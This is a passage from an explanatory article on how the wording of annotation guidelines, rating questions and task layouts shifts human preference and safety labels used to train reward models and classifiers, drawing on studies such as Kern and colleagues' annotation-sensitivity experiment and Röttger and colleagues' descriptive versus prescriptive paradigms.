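# How the Wording of Annotation Guidelines and Rating Questions Shifts Preference Labels

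## How instructions and rating questions turn into training labels

Companies that build AI assistants pay people to compare two of their systems' answers to the same request and pick one. Each pick is recorded as a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce the kind of answer that people chose. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

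Annotators label the data, and those who compare responses are also called raters. They follow an annotation guideline, a document of instructions, definitions and examples, and answer a fixed rating question about each item, such as "Which response is more helpful?" If the guideline or question is worded differently, the same people may label the same responses differently, and a model trained on those labels may then behave differently too. Sometimes the labels should change because people are being asked to judge something else, but sometimes the wording only nudges them toward an answer. The same problem occurs in content moderation, search evaluation and psychology.

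### One comparison

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read the responses they compare, includes a real example. The prompt asked for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. The first response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The second said that humans have put mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments in patties, and made the odd claim that people use mayonnaise as a weapon. The task was to "determine which response is more helpful," and the recorded choice was the second response.

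According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference dataset usually stores only the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one for each comparison. This leaves out the rating question, the guideline and the rater's reasons, although the choice depended on all of these, as well as on the rater's culture and the time available. A rater may favor a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong.

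Annotation guidelines define terms such as "helpful" for raters. OpenAI published excerpts from one guideline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The guideline defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. Such an output should be clear, not ramble, answer the question the person meant to ask, and not assume that "football" means American football. The guideline had similar lists for "truthful" and "harmless". Because the three can conflict, raters were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness for most tasks. The exception was an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, raters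 were to consider which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

OpenAI used that order in its final evaluations, but it had told raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data. The instructions kept changing during the project, partly because the team was still working out what it wanted to measure.

Some of the people who read such guidelines are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks through an online marketplace and may never deal with the requester directly. Contracted raters stay with a project for longer, often through a vendor that recruits and manages them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, screened them with a test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, who needed a relevant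 degree to work on science questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that the buyer and the vendor settle the instructions after they agree a contract, which costs around $500,000 at the smaller end, and that these instructions are intricate and full of corner cases.

Labels come in a few formats. A pairwise choice records which of two responses the rater picked. On a rating scale, the rater gives a number, such as the 1 to 7 for overall quality that OpenAI's raters gave each output. A category label puts an item into a named class. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) at Peking University had people and an AI system jointly sort question-and-answer pairs into 19 kinds of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and three levels of severity.

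Projects often mix these formats. NVIDIA's raters chose among six graded options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a seventh for pairs in which neither response was valid. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert notes that developers commonly discard the strength of a preference before training and keep only which response the rater preferred.

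Different groups of raters can use the same options differently. In NVIDIA's data, the final labels from Scale AI's raters clustered around a clear preference for one response or the other, while those from Translated, a second vendor that handled the multilingual material, clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues speculate that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give firmer judgments, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less.

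Stored choices can be misread when someone reuses them without the question that produced them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the safety of every response in two public datasets. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the model rated 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. Annotators had marked the safer of two responses, which could still be unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the model rated 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. One was a refusal to reveal a US senator's home address, which lost because it was less helpful. Out of 92,840 pairs, only 10,931 had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. These figures depend on how one model judges safety, but the two meanings of "chosen" come from the questions annotators were asked.

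Raters do not always pick the response they think is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that crowdworkers selected the *more harmful* response when Anthropic collected its harmlessness data. Treating those selections as preferences would train a model to favor harmful responses.

### From choices to scores

Developers next train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They usually start from a language model and add a small output layer that produces a score in place of the next word. What ties scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

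P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B. The scores of the two responses are r_A and r_B, which can be any positive or negative numbers, and exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. If the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the probability is 0.73, and if A scores 3 points higher, it is 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

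Lambert derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a simpler one. Each response has a positive strength, p_A or p_B, and A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B), so a response three times as strong as the other wins three times out of four. Writing each strength as e raised to a score, then dividing the numerator and denominator by A's strength, gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

To train the reward model, developers compute a penalty for every labeled pair, −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), where ln is the natural logarithm. The penalty is small when the chosen response already has a much higher score and large when it has a lower one. Training adjusts the model to bring the average penalty down. With many labels for one pair, the penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who picked A. This is the sense in which, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025)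 puts it, training aligns the model's win probabilities with human win rates. Turning the formula around gives the score gap directly:

r_A − r_B = ln(share picking A / share picking B)

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, which requires the same labels. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain similarly. Developers write the guidelines, crowdworkers interpret them, and several aims are combined into one number.

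### One pair, two questions

The labels raters produce can depend heavily on the question they are asked. In an invented example, a hundred raters compare two responses to a user who asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Response A gives full instructions, including a method that could go wrong. Response B offers a few precautions and recommends a pest controller.

Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B. When asked which is more helpful, 70 pick A, so the score gap is ln(70/30) = 0.85 and A ranks above B. When asked which is less harmful, 40 pick A, so the gap is ln(40/60) = −0.41 and B ranks above A. Although both questions are about the same two responses, training on the first set of labels would move a model toward answers like A, and training on the second would move it toward answers like B.

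Real projects seldom assign a hundred raters to one pair. NVIDIA asked for three to five. A reward model learns win rates from many similar pairs, so the arithmetic is only approximate for any single pair. The disagreement between questions is realistic, though. Annotators for *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier safety dataset, ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, because a detailed and accurate answer can be helpful even if it is harmful. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found that reward models trained on pooled labels for both aims frequently did worse than models trained for one.

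The switch from A to B is not strictly a framing effect, because "more helpful" and "less harmful" name different properties. A framing effect is a change in answers between *equivalent* wordings, which leave the question's meaning, and so its correct answer, the same. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate, though the information is the same. If the same hundred people answered both questions about the wasps' nest, at least 30 of them called A more helpful and B less harmful, without contradicting themselves. The switch may show only that the developer changed the question, but bias could also have affected some answers, and the totals alone can't separate the two.

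A fairer test would ask one group which response is more helpful and another group which is less helpful. If ties aren't allowed, picking one response as more helpful implies that the other is less helpful. So if 70 in 100 people pick A as more helpful, about 30 in 100 should pick A as less helpful. If 45 do, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the wording has shifted the result by 15 points.

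Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for framing effects in existing data in which annotators had rated the harm in prompts from 0 to 100. They compared each annotator's ratings of differently worded prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical version. However, the 281 comparisons come from only three pairs of prompts, which the researchers themselves judged to be equivalent. The comparisons also test the wording of the prompts being rated rather than the wording of the rating question.

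### What agreement can show

Annotation projects usually report agreement, the rate at which annotators give the same label. Raw percentages flatter. Two people who toss coins over every pair will agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two raters who each pick the left-hand response half the time have a p_e of 0.5, so if they agree on 80% of pairs, their kappa is 0.6. If two annotators each label 90% of comments harmless and the rest harmful, their p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so agreeing on 86% of comments gives them a kappa of only 0.22. Weighted kappa, used for graded scales, counts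 large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

Published agreement figures are not directly comparable. The 72.6% that OpenAI reported for its training raters is a raw rate, while the figures for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several measures, one of which was to collect up to five annotations per sample and keep the three that agreed most. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.890, also after removing outlying annotations and pairs with large disagreements, and attributes it partly to strict recruitment and quality control. Some of the gain is automatic, because removing annotations that disagree raises agreement among the rest.

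Clearer questions can raise agreement too. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when crowdworkers gave a single overall preference. That is a good reason to split the question, but it doesn't show whether crowdworkers and developers meant the same thing by "helpful".

High agreement does not show that annotators measured the intended construct, the property a label should measure. If every rater mistakes length for helpfulness, kappa will be high but the labels will measure length. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If a whole team shares an unintended reading, its members will agree with one another and each will give the same answer when an item is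 repeated, so consistency checks will not catch the mistake. One of the remedies they propose is to interview annotators about how they understood the criterion.

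## When new wording changes the question and when it biases the answer

When labels shift after someone rewrites a guideline, whether the shift indicates bias depends on what the developer wanted to measure. If the developer wanted annotators to judge something new, the old and new labels measure different constructs, and both sets may be valid. If the developer wanted to measure the same construct as before, at least one of the two wordings has biased the answers.

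### Defining the construct

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a framework from the social sciences that separates deciding what to measure from measuring it. Researchers start with a loose concept, narrow it to an explicit definition, and only then build an instrument, such as a set of annotation guidelines. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. To define it, a team would choose the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list the patterns that count, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The team would then write guidelines with examples and counterexamples. Whether slurs belong on the list is a question about the definition, but if annotators miss listed slurs because the guidelines mention them only on the last page, the problem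 is in the instrument.

Many projects skip the definition. A review cited in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) found that a third of the text collections annotated for negation had no guidelines. Even where guidelines exist, annotators rarely record which part they relied on for a given label (*Let Guidelines Guide You*, 2024), which makes it hard to trace a shift in labels to a particular sentence in the guidelines.

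Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a condition that makes the idea of bias more exact. A question has *measurement invariance* if people who stand at the same point on the construct are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to:

P(answer | θ, g) = P(answer | θ)

θ is the person's position on the construct, g is the group, and the vertical bar means "given". The same formula describes bias from wording if g stands for the wording instead. Two raters who find a response equally helpful, in the sense the requester intended, should be equally likely to call it helpful even if they see different wordings. If they aren't, the wording has affected their answers through something other than the construct.

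Nobody can observe θ, so psychometricians use differential item functioning analysis to compare groups. They match people on their answers to many related questions, then look for single questions that matched people from different groups still answer differently. Annotation projects seldom have enough related questions for this, so they need rougher tests.

### Telling a new question from a biased one

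The easiest test is to show the requester both wordings and ask whether they would accept either one. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent. They reject "Is this response accurate?" paired with "Is this response accurate and complete?", because the second version adds a criterion. They also accept "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" paired with "How dangerous is this prompt?", which is more doubtful. A requester who cares about insults might refuse that pair, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. Asking whether a comment is offensive "to you" or "to anyone" more clearly changes the construct. The requester should decide before seeing any labels, because afterward it is easy to dismiss an unwelcome result by saying that the wording changed the question.

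Sometimes researchers can use an outside criterion to choose between wordings. If "Is this answer accurate?" and "Does this answer contain errors?" produce different error rates, a fact-checker can find out which rate is closer to the truth. Expert labels can also serve as the criterion, provided the experts didn't work from either wording themselves. Harvey and colleagues also describe checking whether labels carry information they shouldn't. In some widely used language-understanding datasets, researchers could predict which annotator had written an example, so the data reflected annotators' habits as well as the task. A requester could check whether labels track response length more closely under one wording than under the other.

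Another test is to show annotators both wordings together. If they notice that a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate are the same fact, they have a reason to make their two answers agree. They have no such reason if they rated the detailed wasps' nest instructions both more helpful and more harmful, and will probably stand by both answers. This test can mislead, though, since people may align their answers only to look consistent.

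All these comparisons need a baseline for how often people change their answers when the wording stays the same, but few projects collect one. Harvey and colleagues cite a count showing that 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported asking the same annotator the same thing twice.

### Facts and rule violations

Two logically equivalent questions can get different answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four simple rules. An item broke a rule if it had any one of three features. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's crdwork marketplace, Mechanical Turk. Some participants saw only the features and answered yes or no to each, without knowing about any rule. The researchers used those answers to determine whether the item broke the rule. Other participants read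 the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then marked which features justified their answer. There were 2,000 items for each rule, and 20 people labeled each item under each procedure.

The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, even though the two procedures would give the same result if people applied the rules mechanically.

| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it has any of these | Extra violations from the factual questions |
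|---|---|---|
| Photos of clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| Photos of meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

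These are average differences in the share of people whose answers implied a violation. For individual items, the two procedures gave significantly different results for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, rising to 63% among meals on which people answering factual questions disagreed.

Some of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. If annotators wrongly say yes to each feature 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of harmless items will get at least one wrong yes and count as violations. But participants who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so the gap already appeared in the answers about single features.

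Balagopalan and colleagues found that labels depended on whether people thought they were describing an item or judging it, and they tested other explanations. One possibility was that people who saw the rule judged "high skin exposure" differently because they were thinking about an office. A third group answered the factual questions with a note about the setting, but their answers still differed significantly from those of people judging violations. On a subsample of items, asking whether something *complied* with the rule instead of whether it *violated* the rule made no significant difference. This was a framing test in the strict sense, because the two wordings are equivalent. Asking for the verdict before or after the features made no significant difference either.

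The researchers suggest that participants gave close calls the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly calling a dog a violation could lead to someone losing an apartment, which is more serious than a factual error about the dog's size. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

The team then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted people's direct judgments of violation. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more likely to predict violations where people saw none. Using the factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. In the comment setting, switching a small model to the direct judgments raised accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model and keeping the factual labels raised accuracy by 2.1%. Results in this setting varied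 considerably between training runs.

These losses show what can happen when a developer collects answers to one question and uses them for another. They don't show that the direct judgments were right, because the researchers used those judgments as the answer key. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system built to reproduce human judgments should be trained on human judgments, but they leave open whether the correct way to apply a rule is to settle the facts first. A school that wants to catch every sugary meal might prefer the factual labels. The gap may also be a different size in ordinary data, since the team picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present.

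### Personal opinion and a written standard

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims for guidelines. Under *descriptive* guidelines, annotators give their own beliefs, so the labels work like survey responses. Under *prescriptive* guidelines, all annotators apply one standard, as a social media company needs when it trains a model to enforce its content policy. They argue that a project should explicitly choose one aim, because guidelines that serve neither produce labels with no clear use.

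To illustrate the difference, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators, who marked each post as hateful or not:

- The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had instructions to ignore what other people might think.
- The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines, along with instructions to ignore personal feelings.
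- The control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group, but had only a short definition: abuse aimed at a protected group or at its members for belonging to it.

In the descriptive group, where annotators gave their own opinions, pairs agreed 73.9% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.20. In the prescriptive group, pairs agreed 93.7% of the time and kappa was 0.78. The control group agreed no more than the descriptive group, at 72.5% and 0.15, and there was no systematic difference between these two groups in which posts their annotators disagreed on. Asking about "criteria" therefore had little effect without a detailed account of what the criteria were. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators given only a brief definition tend to fall back on their own views.

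The gap is probably wider than it would be for ordinary posts. The researchers chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one, and balanced each group between men and women because they expected that to increase disagreement.

The two groups were measuring different constructs, so comparing their kappas of 0.78 and 0.20 doesn't show which group measured its own construct better. For a company enforcing a policy, the higher kappa may mean better data, since disagreement there means that someone misapplied the policy or that the policy is unclear. But a researcher studying what people find hateful wants to record disagreement, and a kappa of 0.20 may accurately reflect a divided public.

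The prescriptive group could also have agreed on the wrong thing. Guidelines that told annotators to mark every post containing a swear word would produce high agreement but miss politely worded hatred. Annotators can also narrow a construct without being told to. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) gives the example of people judging whether images depict violence who gradually adopt their own rule that any image of a bleeding person counts.

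The experiment by Röttger and colleagues measured agreement but didn't separately check whether the labels were correct. One check could compare the annotators' labels with those of the people who wrote the criteria. Another could ask members of the targeted groups whether the criteria leave anything out. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that agreement doesn't imply correctness, but interviewees felt they often had to report high agreement for others to accept their data.

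### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no existing view for the wording to capture or distort, and sort annotators' answers into four types. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to answer. A *constructed preference* is assembled on the spot from whatever stands out. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or an annotator who isn't reading. A *genuine preference* reflects the annotator's real values or tastes, though it may still waver. They recommend excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, fixing the process that produced artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

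Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which some annotators rated the same exchange more than once. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could reasonably call that answer balanced or evasive. A reply that only repeated the user's words got 91 and 50. The researchers found 44 cases in which scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

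The counts don't show how common each type is among ratings in general, because the sample contains only inconsistent ones. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content when they sorted the ratings. This largely explains why they classed all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues also used harm ratings from a second dataset, collected for *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about Seattle's weather, and the example for 100 was a request for help trafficking children. The framing comparisons described earlier used three pairs of these prompts.

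For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. Ratings shifted in both directions, which looks more like inconsistent judgment than bias from the wording. For the two prompts about sabotaging a nuclear reactor, 24.2% gave ratings that far apart, and the averages also differed, at 79.6 for the prompt about overriding control systems and ignoring alarms and 64.7 for the one about manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. This is better evidence of a framing effect, if the prompts are equivalent, as one researcher judged them to be. Nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much ratings would have changed without rewording.

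A small survey by the same team adds little. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded prompts for harm on a scale from 1 to 100. Ratings shifted by 17.7 points on average, and the shift was statistically significant for only one of the two pairs. The paper also reports that about 13% of participants, which would be two people, moved by 15 points or more on at least one pair. That is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift. As in the larger dataset, these results concern the wording of the *prompts being rated*. The survey materials include two wordings of a rating question, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?", but the paper gives no separate result for them.

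The paper's best-known figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but its appendix suggests the number is closer to 11%. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, 17 of 150 majority labels (about 11%) flipped when the researchers kept only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 flipped when they kept only the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to add the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

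A larger problem is how the analysis defines "inconsistent." The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues had deliberately written prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful. An annotator who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones on the same theme could therefore look less consistent than one who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90.

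The annotators in the consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the labels stricter. The analysis does not show that stricter labels are more valid, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Does bias require a neutral wording?

A skeptic could reject the distinction between changing a question and biasing its answer, arguing that critics call a wording biased just because they like it less. Every wording draws attention to something, so no rating question is neutral. And if people often construct their preferences while answering, there may be no earlier answer for a wording to distort. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a version of this objection when they say that one could treat any difference in wording as meaningful.

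The best reply is that bias can be judged against the definition the requester has adopted instead of against a neutral wording. Suppose a requester defines accuracy as the absence of false statements, whether or not the answer is complete. A question that leads raters to mark down short, correct answers is biased relative to that definition, even though any other question would also emphasize something. The requester could have chosen a different definition, but can still be wrong about whether a question measures the chosen one.

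A conflict between labels shows that something has gone wrong, even if no one knows which wording is better. In the earlier example, response A gets 70% of the picks for "more helpful" and 45% for "less helpful", so the two sets of labels conflict. Either at least one set doesn't reflect what raters think, or the raters had no settled view.

The reply is weaker where the definition doesn't cover a point. If nobody has decided whether a helpful answer should include warnings, two wordings may both fit the definition and still lead raters to different conclusions about warnings. Harvey and colleagues would call this ambiguity, meaning that the instructions don't contain enough information to settle the label. Retraining or removing annotators won't fix it, so someone has to extend the definition. Wallach and colleagues argue that users, policymakers and the people affected should have a say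 in that choice, which is easier when the definition exists separately from the guideline.

Constructed preferences have to be measured with more than one wording. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. But a project that uses a single wording can't estimate that percentage, so it can't tell a weak preference that happened to favor A from a strong one.

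## Randomized experiments on annotation instructions

Researchers can measure how much wording matters by randomly assigning annotators to different versions of the instructions, having every group label the same items, and comparing the labels. With enough annotators, the groups will differ only slightly in age, politics, patience and anything else that might affect their answers, so a large gap between their labels must come from the instructions. Comparing labels from before and after a guideline revision provides much weaker evidence, because the items, the staff and their experience have usually changed too.

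A test of wording should change only the wording. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how people and AI systems count things in pictures, describes such a comparison. Two groups of annotators took the same qualification with the same ten images, but only one group read a warning that some images had been altered and an instruction to count only what they saw.

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), a paper on AI annotators, recommends both repeating the same design and varying it, because labels can be reliable and still depend heavily on the design. Comparing two designs can reveal this sensitivity but not its full range, since a third might produce different labels again.

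To test whether a wording effect reaches trained models, researchers train one model on the labels from each version of the instructions, then test every model on every version's labels. If models score best on labels from their own version, they have probably learned something specific to it. If every model scores poorly on one version's labels, those labels may be noisier than the rest.

### Why answers from one annotator are not independent

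An annotator who labels one borderline tweet hateful will probably label the next one hateful too. Some annotators are strict, some misread a definition and some get tired. Earlier items can also affect later answers. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts.

Fifty answers from one person therefore say less about a wording than one answer from each of fifty people. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

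design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers per annotator, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same annotator. If ρ is 0, one person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

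Suppose two versions get 9,000 answers each, 50 per annotator, and about 30% of the answers are "hateful". If the answers were independent, the margin of error for the difference between versions would be about 1.3 percentage points. If ρ is just 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so the 9,000 answers give only as much information as about 2,600 independent ones, and the margin is about 2.5 points. A 2-point gap would therefore look significant if the answers were treated as independent, but not after accounting for ρ.

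Researchers can avoid this mistake by averaging each annotator's answers and comparing the averages, or by using clustered standard errors, which account for similarity among one person's answers. Either correction can greatly weaken the evidence for an effect. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, had some annotators talk to a chatbot about their own experience before rating ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. These annotators gave the posts an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 from annotators who skipped the conversation. When the researchers treated all 1,040 ratings as independent, the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the conversation had no effect, was 0.000039. When they used one average for each of the 104 annotators, it was 0.029.

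The two groups also rated different mixes of posts. In the conversation group, 60% of annotators rated the posts about immigration, compared with 45% in the other group. Comparing ratings post by post avoids that problem, and 25 of the 30 posts got higher harm ratings after the conversation.

Researchers can also give each annotator both versions of the instructions, on different items. Differences in annotators' strictness then cancel out, but annotators may apply what they learned from one version to the other.

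### Five screen layouts, one set of definitions

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) varied the instructions for an annotation task and trained models on the resulting labels. They introduced the term in the title for the effect of data collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them. They took 3,000 English-language tweets from an older dataset, including many on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and recruited 917 annotators in the United States through Prolific, a platform for online studies. They randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, in which the annotator labeled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet received three sets of labels per version, or about 45,000 sets in all.

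All annotators read the same tutorial. It defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred toward a group or is meant to insult or humiliate its members, and offensive language as language that is highly offensive to some people but does not qualify as hate speech. Only the number of screens and the order of the questions varied, so the experiment is better evidence about the annotation instrument as a whole than about wording.

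| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
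| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The gap between the highest and lowest shares was 7.4 percentage points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with a generous allowance for clustering.

Smaller gaps are less certain. When the two questions came on consecutive screens, annotators labeled 29.6% of tweets as hate speech if that question came first and 28.2% if it came second. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93 for this difference, and values above about 2 usually count as significant. But treating the roughly 18,000 answers as independent gives only about 2.1, and accounting for clustering would normally reduce that. Matching the answers by tweet could raise it, though probably not to 5.93. An earlier experiment by four of the same researchers found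 a larger order effect, with 46.6% labeled as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

The single-screen version produced the lowest share of both labels. The researchers suggest that annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing both options together made them think more about the difference. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. The tutorial may also have contributed, because it defined offensive language as falling short of hate speech but let annotators choose both. An annotator who took this definition literally had a reason to tick only one box on a shared screen, but might have said yes to both questions when asked separately. If so, the layout changed how annotators applied an unclear definition.

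When annotators went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, each label was less common if it came in the second pass. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue but did not test for it.

The team then fine-tuned BERT, an older language model often adapted to classify text, on each version's labels for 2,250 tweets and kept the other 750 for testing. The table gives each model's *balanced* accuracy on test labels pooled across all five versions. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common answer. The best and worst models were 3.0 points apart for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech.

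The model trained on single-screen labels did worst at identifying offensive language. One reason may be that four fifths of the test labels came from versions in which annotators marked more tweets as offensive. This isn't the whole explanation, because the model also did worst on a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff for calling a tweet offensive. It ranked a random tweet labeled offensive above a random tweet without the label 84.6% of the time, compared with 85.7% to 86.6% for the other models.

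Each score is an average over ten training runs. Averaging reduces chance variation from training, but not from which annotators happened to get each version, so gaps of 2 or 3 points call for some caution.

In the cross-tests, models did not score higher on labels from the layout they were trained on, as would be expected if each layout produced labels with a distinct idea of offensiveness. The choice of test labels often mattered more than the choice of training labels. Models of offensive language scored below average on the single-screen labels, while models of hate speech scored highest on them. The same model's score can therefore change with the layout used to collect the test labels. Kern and colleagues suggest mixing layouts when collecting data, partly to make test sets more varied.

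Models trained on different versions also agreed with one another more than the labels did. For hate speech, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.48 to 0.60 between the versions' majority labels but 0.75 to 0.84 between the models' predictions. With three annotators per tweet, majority labels would vary considerably even if different annotators used the same version. Nobody repeated a version with new annotators, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from the layouts.

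### What counts as an important word

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, varied the wording of the instructions. Their annotators highlighted the words that justified a known answer, such as the words that make a movie review positive. Researchers use these highlights to evaluate methods for explaining AI decisions, and a method does well if it picks out the same words as people. The annotators worked on 100 sentences from movie reviews and 100 commonsense questions, with three annotators for each.

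Four of the seven instructions were vague, asking for "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth told annotators to highlight a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. The remaining two combined a vague instruction with four examples, in which only key words were highlighted in one case and longer phrases in the other.

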